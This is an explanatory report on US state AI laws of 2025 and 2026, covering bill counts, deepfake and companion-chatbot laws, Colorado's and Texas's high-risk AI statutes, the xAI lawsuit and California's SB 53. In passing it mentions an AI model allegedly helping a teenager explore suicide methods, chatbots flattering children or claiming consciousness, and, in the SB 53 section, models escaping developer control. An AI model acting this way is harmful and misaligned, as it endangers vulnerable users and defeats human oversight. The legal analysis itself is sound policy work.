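# US state AI legislation in 2025: SB 53, the RAISE Act, TRAIGA and the fight over federal preemption

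## How many AI laws did US states pass in 2025, and what do most of them do?

Most US law written specifically for artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025. Its one major AI statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, requires social media platforms to remove sexual images, including AI-generated ones, when the person shown did not consent and asks for removal. State legislatures passed laws on fake images, chatbots, and the use of AI in medicine and pricing. California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) also passed laws on the most powerful models.

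A state bill usually has to pass two chambers, and the governor can then veto it. Legislatures seldom override vetoes. They also have little time to pass bills. Texas and Montana hold a regular session only every second year, and the Texas session lasts 140 days. The state attorney general typically enforces a law by suing for civil penalties. Some laws also let injured people sue (a "private right of action"), which exposes a company to many more possible plaintiffs.

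Federal preemption means that a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, as the Constitution requires. Congress can also preempt state law deliberately by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject at all.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how many AI laws the states passed in 2025 range from 6 to 219, depending mostly on what counts as an AI law.

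MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, defines AI legislation broadly. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes study committees, budget items for AI education, self-driving cars and facial recognition. A database at Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab is broader still. Winters and Weiland (2025) analysed it in *Debunking The Deregulators* for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The Transparency Coalition (2025), which publishes a yearly report on state AI laws, tracked about half as many bills as MultiState.

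Two privacy organisations count far fewer because they focus on what companies would have to comply with. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, includes only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private development or use of AI. It leaves out changes to criminal statutes, bills that mention AI in passing, and fields such as elections and housing, but includes bills on government use that would probably bind private vendors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is stricter. Its tracker lists only bills that govern private organisations across all sectors, so it omits laws on AI in hospitals or in hiring.

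| Count | Bills | Laws | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt database, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 | August 11, 2025 |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | end of 2025 |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | late October 2025 |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 (11 signed, 9 awaiting a governor) | October 2025 |
| IAPP tracker, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 | July 2025 |

The year-end figures come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which puts the 2024 totals at 634 bills and 99 laws. From 2024 to 2025, the number of bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws rose by less than half. The 12% pass rate for 2025 is slightly too low because New York and several other states often introduce the same measure in both chambers. MultiState counts New York's matching bills separately when legislators introduce them, but as one law when they pass.

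Opponents of state regulation have used the figure of 1,000 bills to argue for a federal moratorium. Winters and Weiland object that the figure measures very little. They cite Dean Ball, an official in the Trump White House's science office, for the view that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. They also point out that state legislators introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year, of which about 0.4% concern AI. The first point is stronger, because one broad law in a large state can change how a company works across the country, which makes the share of all bills a poor measure of the burden. The requirements of the enacted laws matter much more, and MultiState's breakdown of them supports the objection. Of the 144 laws, 67 deal with deepfakes, 22 bind only public bodies, and 27 impose no duties on anyone. The other 28 impose specific duties on private developers or deployers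 (the companies that build AI systems and those that use them on people).

Even those 28 laws are mostly narrow. Of the 26 that MultiState had found by November, 15 regulated deployers in one trade or setting. Nevada's AB 325, for example, bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. California's AB 578 requires food delivery platforms to give customers a way to reach a person. No state enacted a new law against algorithmic discrimination modeled on Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Texas passed its broad bill, TRAIGA, only after legislators had removed many of its duties on businesses.

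### Deepfakes, digital replicas and elections

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counted 301 deepfake bills, 68 of them enacted by August, mostly on sexual images. The firm's year-end figure is 67, so it evidently reclassified some. MultiState calls deepfakes an easy target for legislators, which makes sense because the laws mostly punish the person who makes or spreads the image and impose no duties on the company that built the model.

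A few also cover apps, websites and the companies that provide services to them. Texas's SB 441 requires apps and websites to take down a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request. Under California's AB 621, a company that provides services to a deepfake pornography site can become liable if it receives evidence of what the site does and fails to take the necessary steps to stop providing those services within 30 days.

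Digital replica laws cover the commercial use of AI copies of a person's likeness, such as an actor's face or a singer's voice. Lawmakers in 22 states considered them in 2025, and four enacted one: Arkansas (HB 1071), Montana (HB 513), Pennsylvania (SB 649) and Utah (SB 271).

Election deepfakes had been the main concern before the 2024 vote. Some states ban AI depictions of candidates during the election season, while others allow them with a label. These laws have fared worse in court because they restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against two 2024 California laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez held that it was preempted by Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their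 users post. He struck down AB 2839, which restricted the distribution of such content, for violating the First Amendment.

### Companion chatbots

Chatbots were a harder problem for legislators because the product itself can cause the harm. By 2025, several families had sued chatbot companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that year, alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had helped him explore methods. California responded with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025.

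California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice assistants that form no lasting relationship. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how its maker markets it, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

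Some of the duties protect every user. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificial. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online.

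SB 243 adds three duties when an operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The knowledge requirement limits these duties considerably, because an operator that never asks a user's age may never know it.

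From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they use. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives that date as the start of the whole law, but the other duties have applied since January 1, 2026. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

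The bill was stronger when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it in July 2025. That version required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary, and required operators to report how often the *chatbot* had brought up suicide. Both requirements were removed before Newsom signed the bill. The loss of the second matters because a count of referrals shows how often the safeguard worked, but not how often the chatbot made things worse. Not all secondary sources reflect the amendments. Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) still lists a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which the enacted text does not contain.

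New York acted earlier, through a budget bill (A 3008) of May 9, 2025. It too requires safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts and a notice that the user is not talking to a human, but the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. Maine's LD 1727 is only a disclosure law. It bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are talking to a human, unless the business clearly says otherwise.

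On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that two trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, came to support SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network opposed both.

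Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent". But he warned, in the veto message quoted in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and wrote that adolescents must learn to use AI safely. Bauer-Kahan replied, in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), that the bill would still have allowed educational tools. The dispute is over the phrase "not foreseeably capable". A language model can produce almost any text if a user pushes it hard enough, so a cautious company might well have concluded that it had to shut children out to be safe. That wording made Newsom's worry fair, though he was objecting to the standard of proof and did not address the list of harms.

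In 2026 the legislature adopted a different standard in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported it. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The law replaces SB 243's three duties for known minors with a much longer list, most of which takes effect on July 1, 2027.

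Operators can no longer avoid these duties by not knowing a user's age, and must either determine it or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, operators will get the age largely from a signal that phones and app stores must pass on under the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), another California law of 2025. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the default settings for a child turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

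Much of AB 1064's list of harms also returns. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or flattering the child excessively. A company that makes a serious effort can meet that standard even if it sometimes fails, but it could hardly have complied with the vetoed bill that way. Operators must also get independent audits, as AB 1064 would have required, but the first audit of chatbots already on the market is not due until January 1, 2029.

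### AI therapy

States also passed a few narrow bills on health care. By August 2025, MultiState counted 9 enacted out of 83. Several deal with insurance. Nebraska's LB 77 and Maryland's HB 820, for example, bar insurers' reviewers from denying care based solely on an algorithm. The laws on therapy differ more from state to state because legislators disagreed about whether a machine should offer it at all.

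Illinois HB 1806, signed on August 1, 2025, allows only licensed people to provide psychotherapy, and this rule also covers services that offer it through AI over the internet. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and for what the act calls "supplementary support", in some cases only with the client's consent. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. Gluck and colleagues note that companies with general-purpose chatbots may also need guardrails to keep their products from acting as therapists.

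Nevada's AB 406 bars AI from practising mental or behavioural health care, and bars claims that a system can do so. Providers may use AI only for administrative support, and must independently review any report or analysis it produces. The law also bars schools from using AI to do the core mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they are not human. Suppliers may not sell or share identifiable health information or what users type, and they must label any advertisements in the conversation. A supplier that adopts certain written policies gains an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true.

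A ban protects people from bad automated advice, but it takes a cheap service away from people who have no therapist. Utah allows the service and relies on disclosure and privacy rules, which do little for a user who gets bad advice from the chatbot.

### Newsom's other decisions

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reviews the more than a dozen AI bills, apart from SB 53, that California's governor had to decide on in autumn 2025. He signed most of them. AB 316 may have the broadest reach. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty, but it removes one defense in lawsuits that people can already bring.

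AB 489 bars AI products from using terms or letters that imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. AB 325 makes it unlawful to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce another business into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. SB 524 requires police to disclose when AI wrote any part of an official report and to keep the first draft. Newsom also signed AB 853, which delayed the start of the California AI Transparency Act from January 1 to August 2, 2026. That 2024 law requires large providers of generative AI to offer a free tool for detecting AI content. Newsom wrote that the act presented "implementation challenges" and asked the legislature to fix them before the new date.

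Newsom's most important veto outside child safety was of SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to give workers written notice when they used automated systems for employment decisions such as hiring or discipline. In his veto message, Newsom shared the concern about misuse but objected that the bill's notice requirements were unfocused and would cover businesses using even innocuous tools. He also thought its limits on employers were too broad, and he preferred to see first how new state privacy regulations on automated decisions worked. He gave similar reasons for vetoing AB 1064, whose aim he supported but which he considered too broad.

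### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana instead limited its own power to regulate computing. Its Right to Compute Act, SB 212, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", which include hardware, software and AI systems. Any government restriction on them must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts apply much the same test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights, and they strike down most of the laws they review under it.

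State senator Daniel Zolnikov, the sponsor, and the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, argued that people exercise their rights of property and free expression when they own and run computers. On that view, a state should need the same kind of justification to limit computing as it needs to limit speech. But "computing" includes a lot of ordinary commercial activity, which states can normally regulate with much weaker justification.

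The act still allows some rules. It counts protecting people from harmful deepfakes among the compelling interests. It also requires deployers to have a risk management policy where AI controls a critical infrastructure facility, although a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. Because the act is an ordinary statute, a later Montana legislature can amend it or pass a conflicting law. The act does not override federal rules.

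## Why did broad laws on high-risk AI fail or shrink in Virginia, Connecticut, Colorado and Texas?

Some legislators proposed a single law for every AI system that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, instead of narrow laws on one product or trade. Colorado passed such a law in 2024, and legislators in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas introduced similar bills for the 2025 sessions. None of the four states had such a law in force at the end of 2025. Governors of both parties feared that acting early would drive companies elsewhere. In Colorado, developers and deployers also could not agree on who should pay when an AI system discriminates.

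### The Colorado model

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* on May 17, 2024. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or on what terms. Even if a person makes the final choice, an AI recommendation can be a substantial factor if it contributes to the decision and could change the outcome.

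The act's central duty requires both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" means the definition includes disparate impact, which is unequal results even if nobody intended them.

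The act then sets out what care requires of companies. A developer must give deployers documentation on the system's training data, limits and testing for bias. A deployer must run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment at least once a year and check annually that the system is not discriminating. It must tell people before using the system on them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the main reasons and the AI's part in them, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from the program and the assessments under certain conditions.

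Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A company that has met its specific duties gets a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, so the paperwork also gives it some legal protection.

### The working group that spread it

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, led the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, where legislators compared drafts and heard from experts. The group grew to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, including the sponsors of the bills in the other three states: Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, Michelle Maldonado in Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, in Texas. They wanted shared definitions so that companies would not face a different law in every state.

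The Future of Privacy Forum, the organization behind one of the narrower counts of 2025 bills, convened the group. Opponents of regulation saw its role as a way to bring European-style rules to the states before anyone had shown that they worked. Some consumer advocates objected that the forum takes money from large technology companies, which might therefore shape the bills meant to restrain them. The bills give both criticisms some support, since their impact assessments resemble European regulation, while the presumption of reasonable care and the lack of private lawsuits are terms that companies usually seek.

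### Virginia: a veto

Maldonado's HB 2094, in Virginia, came closest to becoming a second state law like Colorado's. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, and required impact assessments, notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to appeal. But it was narrower than Colorado's act, because most duties applied only when the AI's output was the principal basis for a decision. Only the attorney general could have enforced it, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful.

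The bill passed the House of Delegates 51 to 47 and the Senate 21 to 19. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. Those margins left its supporters no prospect of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

Youngkin argued in his veto message that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. He called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and especially hard on small firms and startups without large legal departments, and predicted that Virginia would lose jobs and investment. The point about small firms has some force, since an impact assessment costs a startup proportionally more than it costs a bank. The argument from existing law is weaker, because those laws forbid discrimination but generally do not require a company to test its software for it or to tell applicants that software was involved.

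### Connecticut: a veto threat

In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed a bill sponsored by a member of his own party. Maroney's SB 2 passed the state Senate 24 to 12 in 2024 but failed when Lamont made his opposition clear. Maroney narrowed the bill, and the Senate passed it 32 to 4 in May 2025, but Lamont still opposed it and the House did not take it up before the session ended in June.

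Lamont worried that a small state regulating AI on its own would deter companies, and that 50 separate state laws would be worse than one national standard. The working group was meant to address the second concern with shared definitions, but those help only once several states have adopted them. After Virginia's veto, and with Colorado's governor asking for a delay, Connecticut would have been acting nearly alone.

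Connecticut did pass an AI law in 2026, the CART Act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that its first obligations began on October 1. One requires employers that file mass layoff notices under the federal WARN Act to disclose whether the layoffs involved AI. This duty does not require employers to check AI systems for bias.

### Colorado: two failed repairs and a delay

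Polis had doubts about Colorado's act from the day he signed it. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which seeks to have the act struck down, quotes his signing statement, in which he worried about the act's effect on an industry driving technological progress in the state. Within weeks of signing it, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez jointly announced that they wanted to revise the act.

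Their first attempt, late in the 2025 session, was an amending bill that would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of AI that violates an existing anti-discrimination law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. The change would have tied the act more closely to settled law and left less room to argue about what "unlawful impact" meant. Industry and consumer groups could not agree on the package, and the bill failed in committee in May. On May 5, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three of the state's members of Congress asked the legislature to delay the act's start date from February 1, 2026, to January 2027, but legislators adjourned without doing so.

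Polis then called a special session for August 2025, in part to deal with the act. The hardest question was liability. The 2024 act gave developers and deployers separate duties and left in place people's existing claims under other laws. It did not settle how a developer and a deployer should share the cost if a rejected applicant won such a claim. Rodriguez's special-session bill proposed joint and several liability, under which the injured person could collect the full amount from either company. Developers objected that they would be paying for customers' conduct they could not control. Deployers such as hospitals and schools objected that they could not examine how a product they had bought worked. Each side had a reasonable case, and a compromise collapsed within days. Legislators cut the bill to a single change, a new start date of June 30, 2026. That gave them one more regular session,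 ending in May, to reach an agreement.

### Texas: a much smaller law

Capriglione's first draft, HB 1709 of December 2024, followed the Colorado model closely. It would have required developers, deployers and distributors of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and it called for impact assessments and notices to consumers. It would also have banned some uses, such as social scoring, by companies as well as government. Technology companies and conservative groups objected strongly. In March 2025 Capriglione introduced a replacement, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22. The law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), took effect on January 1, 2026.

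HB 149 dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments. For private companies, it mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or others or commit crimes, to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, to infringe constitutional rights, or to produce child sexual abuse material and certain sexual deepfakes. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show an intent to discriminate.

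Government agencies face more rules. They may not use AI for social scoring, which is rating people's behavior or characteristics in a way that leads to unjustified bad treatment. The act also restricts their use of AI to identify people from biometric data without consent, and it requires them to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

Only the attorney general can enforce TRAIGA, and a company must get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed but did not, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be fixed, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues. A company has a defense if it found the problem through its own testing or substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The act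 also creates a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licenses and rules, though the act's core prohibitions still apply.

Supporters regard TRAIGA as a model for Republican states. It forbids conduct that almost everyone condemns, spares companies routine paperwork and gives them a reason to adopt a risk framework voluntarily. Consumer advocates reply that it requires very little of private companies, because few of them set out to discriminate or incite suicide, and much of what it bans was already illegal. The text mostly supports the critics. TRAIGA does give the attorney general one useful power, to demand information about a system's purpose, data, performance and safeguards after a complaint. But people have to suspect a problem before they can complain, and private employers don't have to tell applicants that they use AI.

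### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose an employer with 500 staff buys software to screen job applications. The software rejects 60% of applicants over 50 and 30% of everyone else. Nobody intended this, but the software learned from past hires, who were mostly young.

Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect, would have required the employer to look for this pattern in its yearly assessment and review. The employer would also have had to tell applicants beforehand that AI was involved, and give those it rejected reasons and a way to appeal. If it found algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. The developer would have had 90 days after discovering the problem, or receiving a credible report of it, to warn the attorney general and its other known customers.

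The two-to-one ratio alone would not have proved a violation, because the act covers only *unlawful* impact. The employer could have argued that the software measured something the job really required. The law on age discrimination is also unsettled. Two federal appeals courts, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), held that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, but those rulings do not bind Colorado, and states can protect applicants more broadly. If the impact was unlawful, the attorney general would still have had to show that the employer failed to take reasonable care. An employer that ignored the figures would have risked penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It would have had a defense if it had found the pattern in an internal review, fixed it and otherwise followed NIST's framework and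 its international counterpart.

Under TRAIGA, the same ratio does not prove a violation. The attorney general would need other evidence of intent, such as an email asking the vendor for younger candidates. Continuing to use the software after learning of the pattern might help prove intent, but knowledge is not the same as intent under the act. The employer has no duty to measure rejection rates or explain a rejection. Applicants in Texas can still bring claims under ordinary age discrimination law, but they would first have to find out that software had screened them.

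### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. In March 2026 Polis released new liability language, described in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). A developer would be liable for discriminatory results when the deployer used the tool as designed, and the deployer would be liable if it had modified the tool or used it in a way the developer did not intend. This made each company responsible for what it could control. Agreement followed quickly, and legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

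The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk management programs, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). What remains is mostly a set of individual rights. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Deployers must give notice before using it, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must describe the technology's role in plain language and explain the person's rights, which include correcting inaccurate data and asking for human review.

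The new act both weakened and strengthened the right to human review. Deployers now have to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so they can cite cost as a reason not to. But the 2024 act did not define what a human review had to involve, and the new one requires a trained reviewer who has authority to overrule the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and does not simply defer to the system.

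The largest change for the employer with the hiring tool is that it no longer has to check whether the software rejects older people more often. The new law does not require anyone to compare rejection rates or report them. A rejected 58-year-old can learn that software played a part and ask a person to review the decision, but cannot tell from one application that the software rejects older people twice as often. If applicants sue under existing discrimination law, the employer and the developer are each liable for their share of the fault. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for.

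Colorado's law is still broader than California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules apply only to larger businesses and data brokers, and only where the technology substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law has no size threshold, includes nonprofits and also covers tools that only assist a human.

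### xAI's lawsuit and the pause in enforcement

On April 9, 2026, before legislators had introduced the replacement, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 act. xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its Grok model says on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that the act regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The equal protection claim is based on an exemption for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI reads as permitting discrimination the state favors.

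The exemption applies only if the sole purpose of using AI is to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants. It does not mention preferring some of them when decisions are made.

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Justice Department objected to the same exemption and to the requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. In its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it argues that a deployer can remove disparities only by adjusting its system with demographics in mind, and that doing so is itself discriminatory. This second objection is broader because it would threaten any law that makes companies correct unequal results they did not intend. However, an employer can sometimes correct such results without treating anyone differently by age or race, for example by dropping an input that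 has little to do with the job.

SB 26-189 removed much of what xAI had attacked, including the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and the developer's usage policy forbids such use. xAI may have trouble qualifying for that exclusion because it said in its complaint that Grok can help recruiters screen resumes and mortgage brokers speed up underwriting.

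The court has not ruled on any of these claims. On April 27 it approved a pause the parties had agreed on. The pause covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction and amend its complaint if necessary. Weiser may not investigate or sue over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order does not limit this protection to xAI. As of November 16, the docket showed no request for an injunction.

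The timetable therefore depends on the rules, which the new law requires Weiser to adopt by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to August 11, and a revised draft followed on October 6. At the hearing on October 26, EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw (2026) objected for the Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. But the court's order is binding, and it gives companies some of the time they asked for. Their duties begin on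 January 1, but Weiser cannot pursue violations from the weeks or months before the cutoff, even if xAI loses.

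## What do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require, and what has SB 53 achieved so far?

Unlike Colorado's law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act aim to reduce the chance that a frontier model, one of the largest general-purpose AI systems, contributes to a disaster. They cover the few companies that build these models. Both laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but neither sets a technical safety standard.

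### SB 1047 and the working group

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first tried a stricter approach in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offenses.

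Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also thought the bill failed to account for how and where a model was used, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

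Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford (who had opposed SB 1047), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group's final report, of June 17, 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices but disclose them, and outsiders would have ways to check. The report favored incident reporting, independent evaluations and whistleblower protections, but endorsed no particular bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) noted that most of this resembled the vetoed SB 1047, except that the report hardly discussed legal liability.

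Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 began as a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. On July 9, after the Senate had passed it 37 to 0, Wiener added requirements for safety disclosures and incident reports based on the working group's advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025).

### What changed between July and September 2025

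The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the bill's July text. The bill then defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had to report incidents to the attorney general. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million, to spare startups, and annual independent audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

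The audit duty lasted about six weeks, until the Assembly Appropriations Committee struck it on August 29. The committee also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, according to its *Preliminary Results* (2025). By September 2 the casualty threshold had fallen to 50 people, but the attorney general would still receive the reports, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). Amendments of September 5 directed the reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services instead.

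The lower casualty threshold widened the bill, but most of the other late changes narrowed it. The privacy committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025) of September 11, lists them. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. They also made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential and limited most reportable incidents to those that had already hurt someone. The July version had counted theft of a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior) even if no harm followed, and loss of control that damaged only property.

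The Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 and the Senate agreed 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers two tiers of developers, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

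A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The risks that count are those of a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
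- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights and whether it uses outside evaluators. The company chooses its own policies, but they become legally binding once it publishes them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

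Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers have to include little more than a description of the product and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details.

Companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests.

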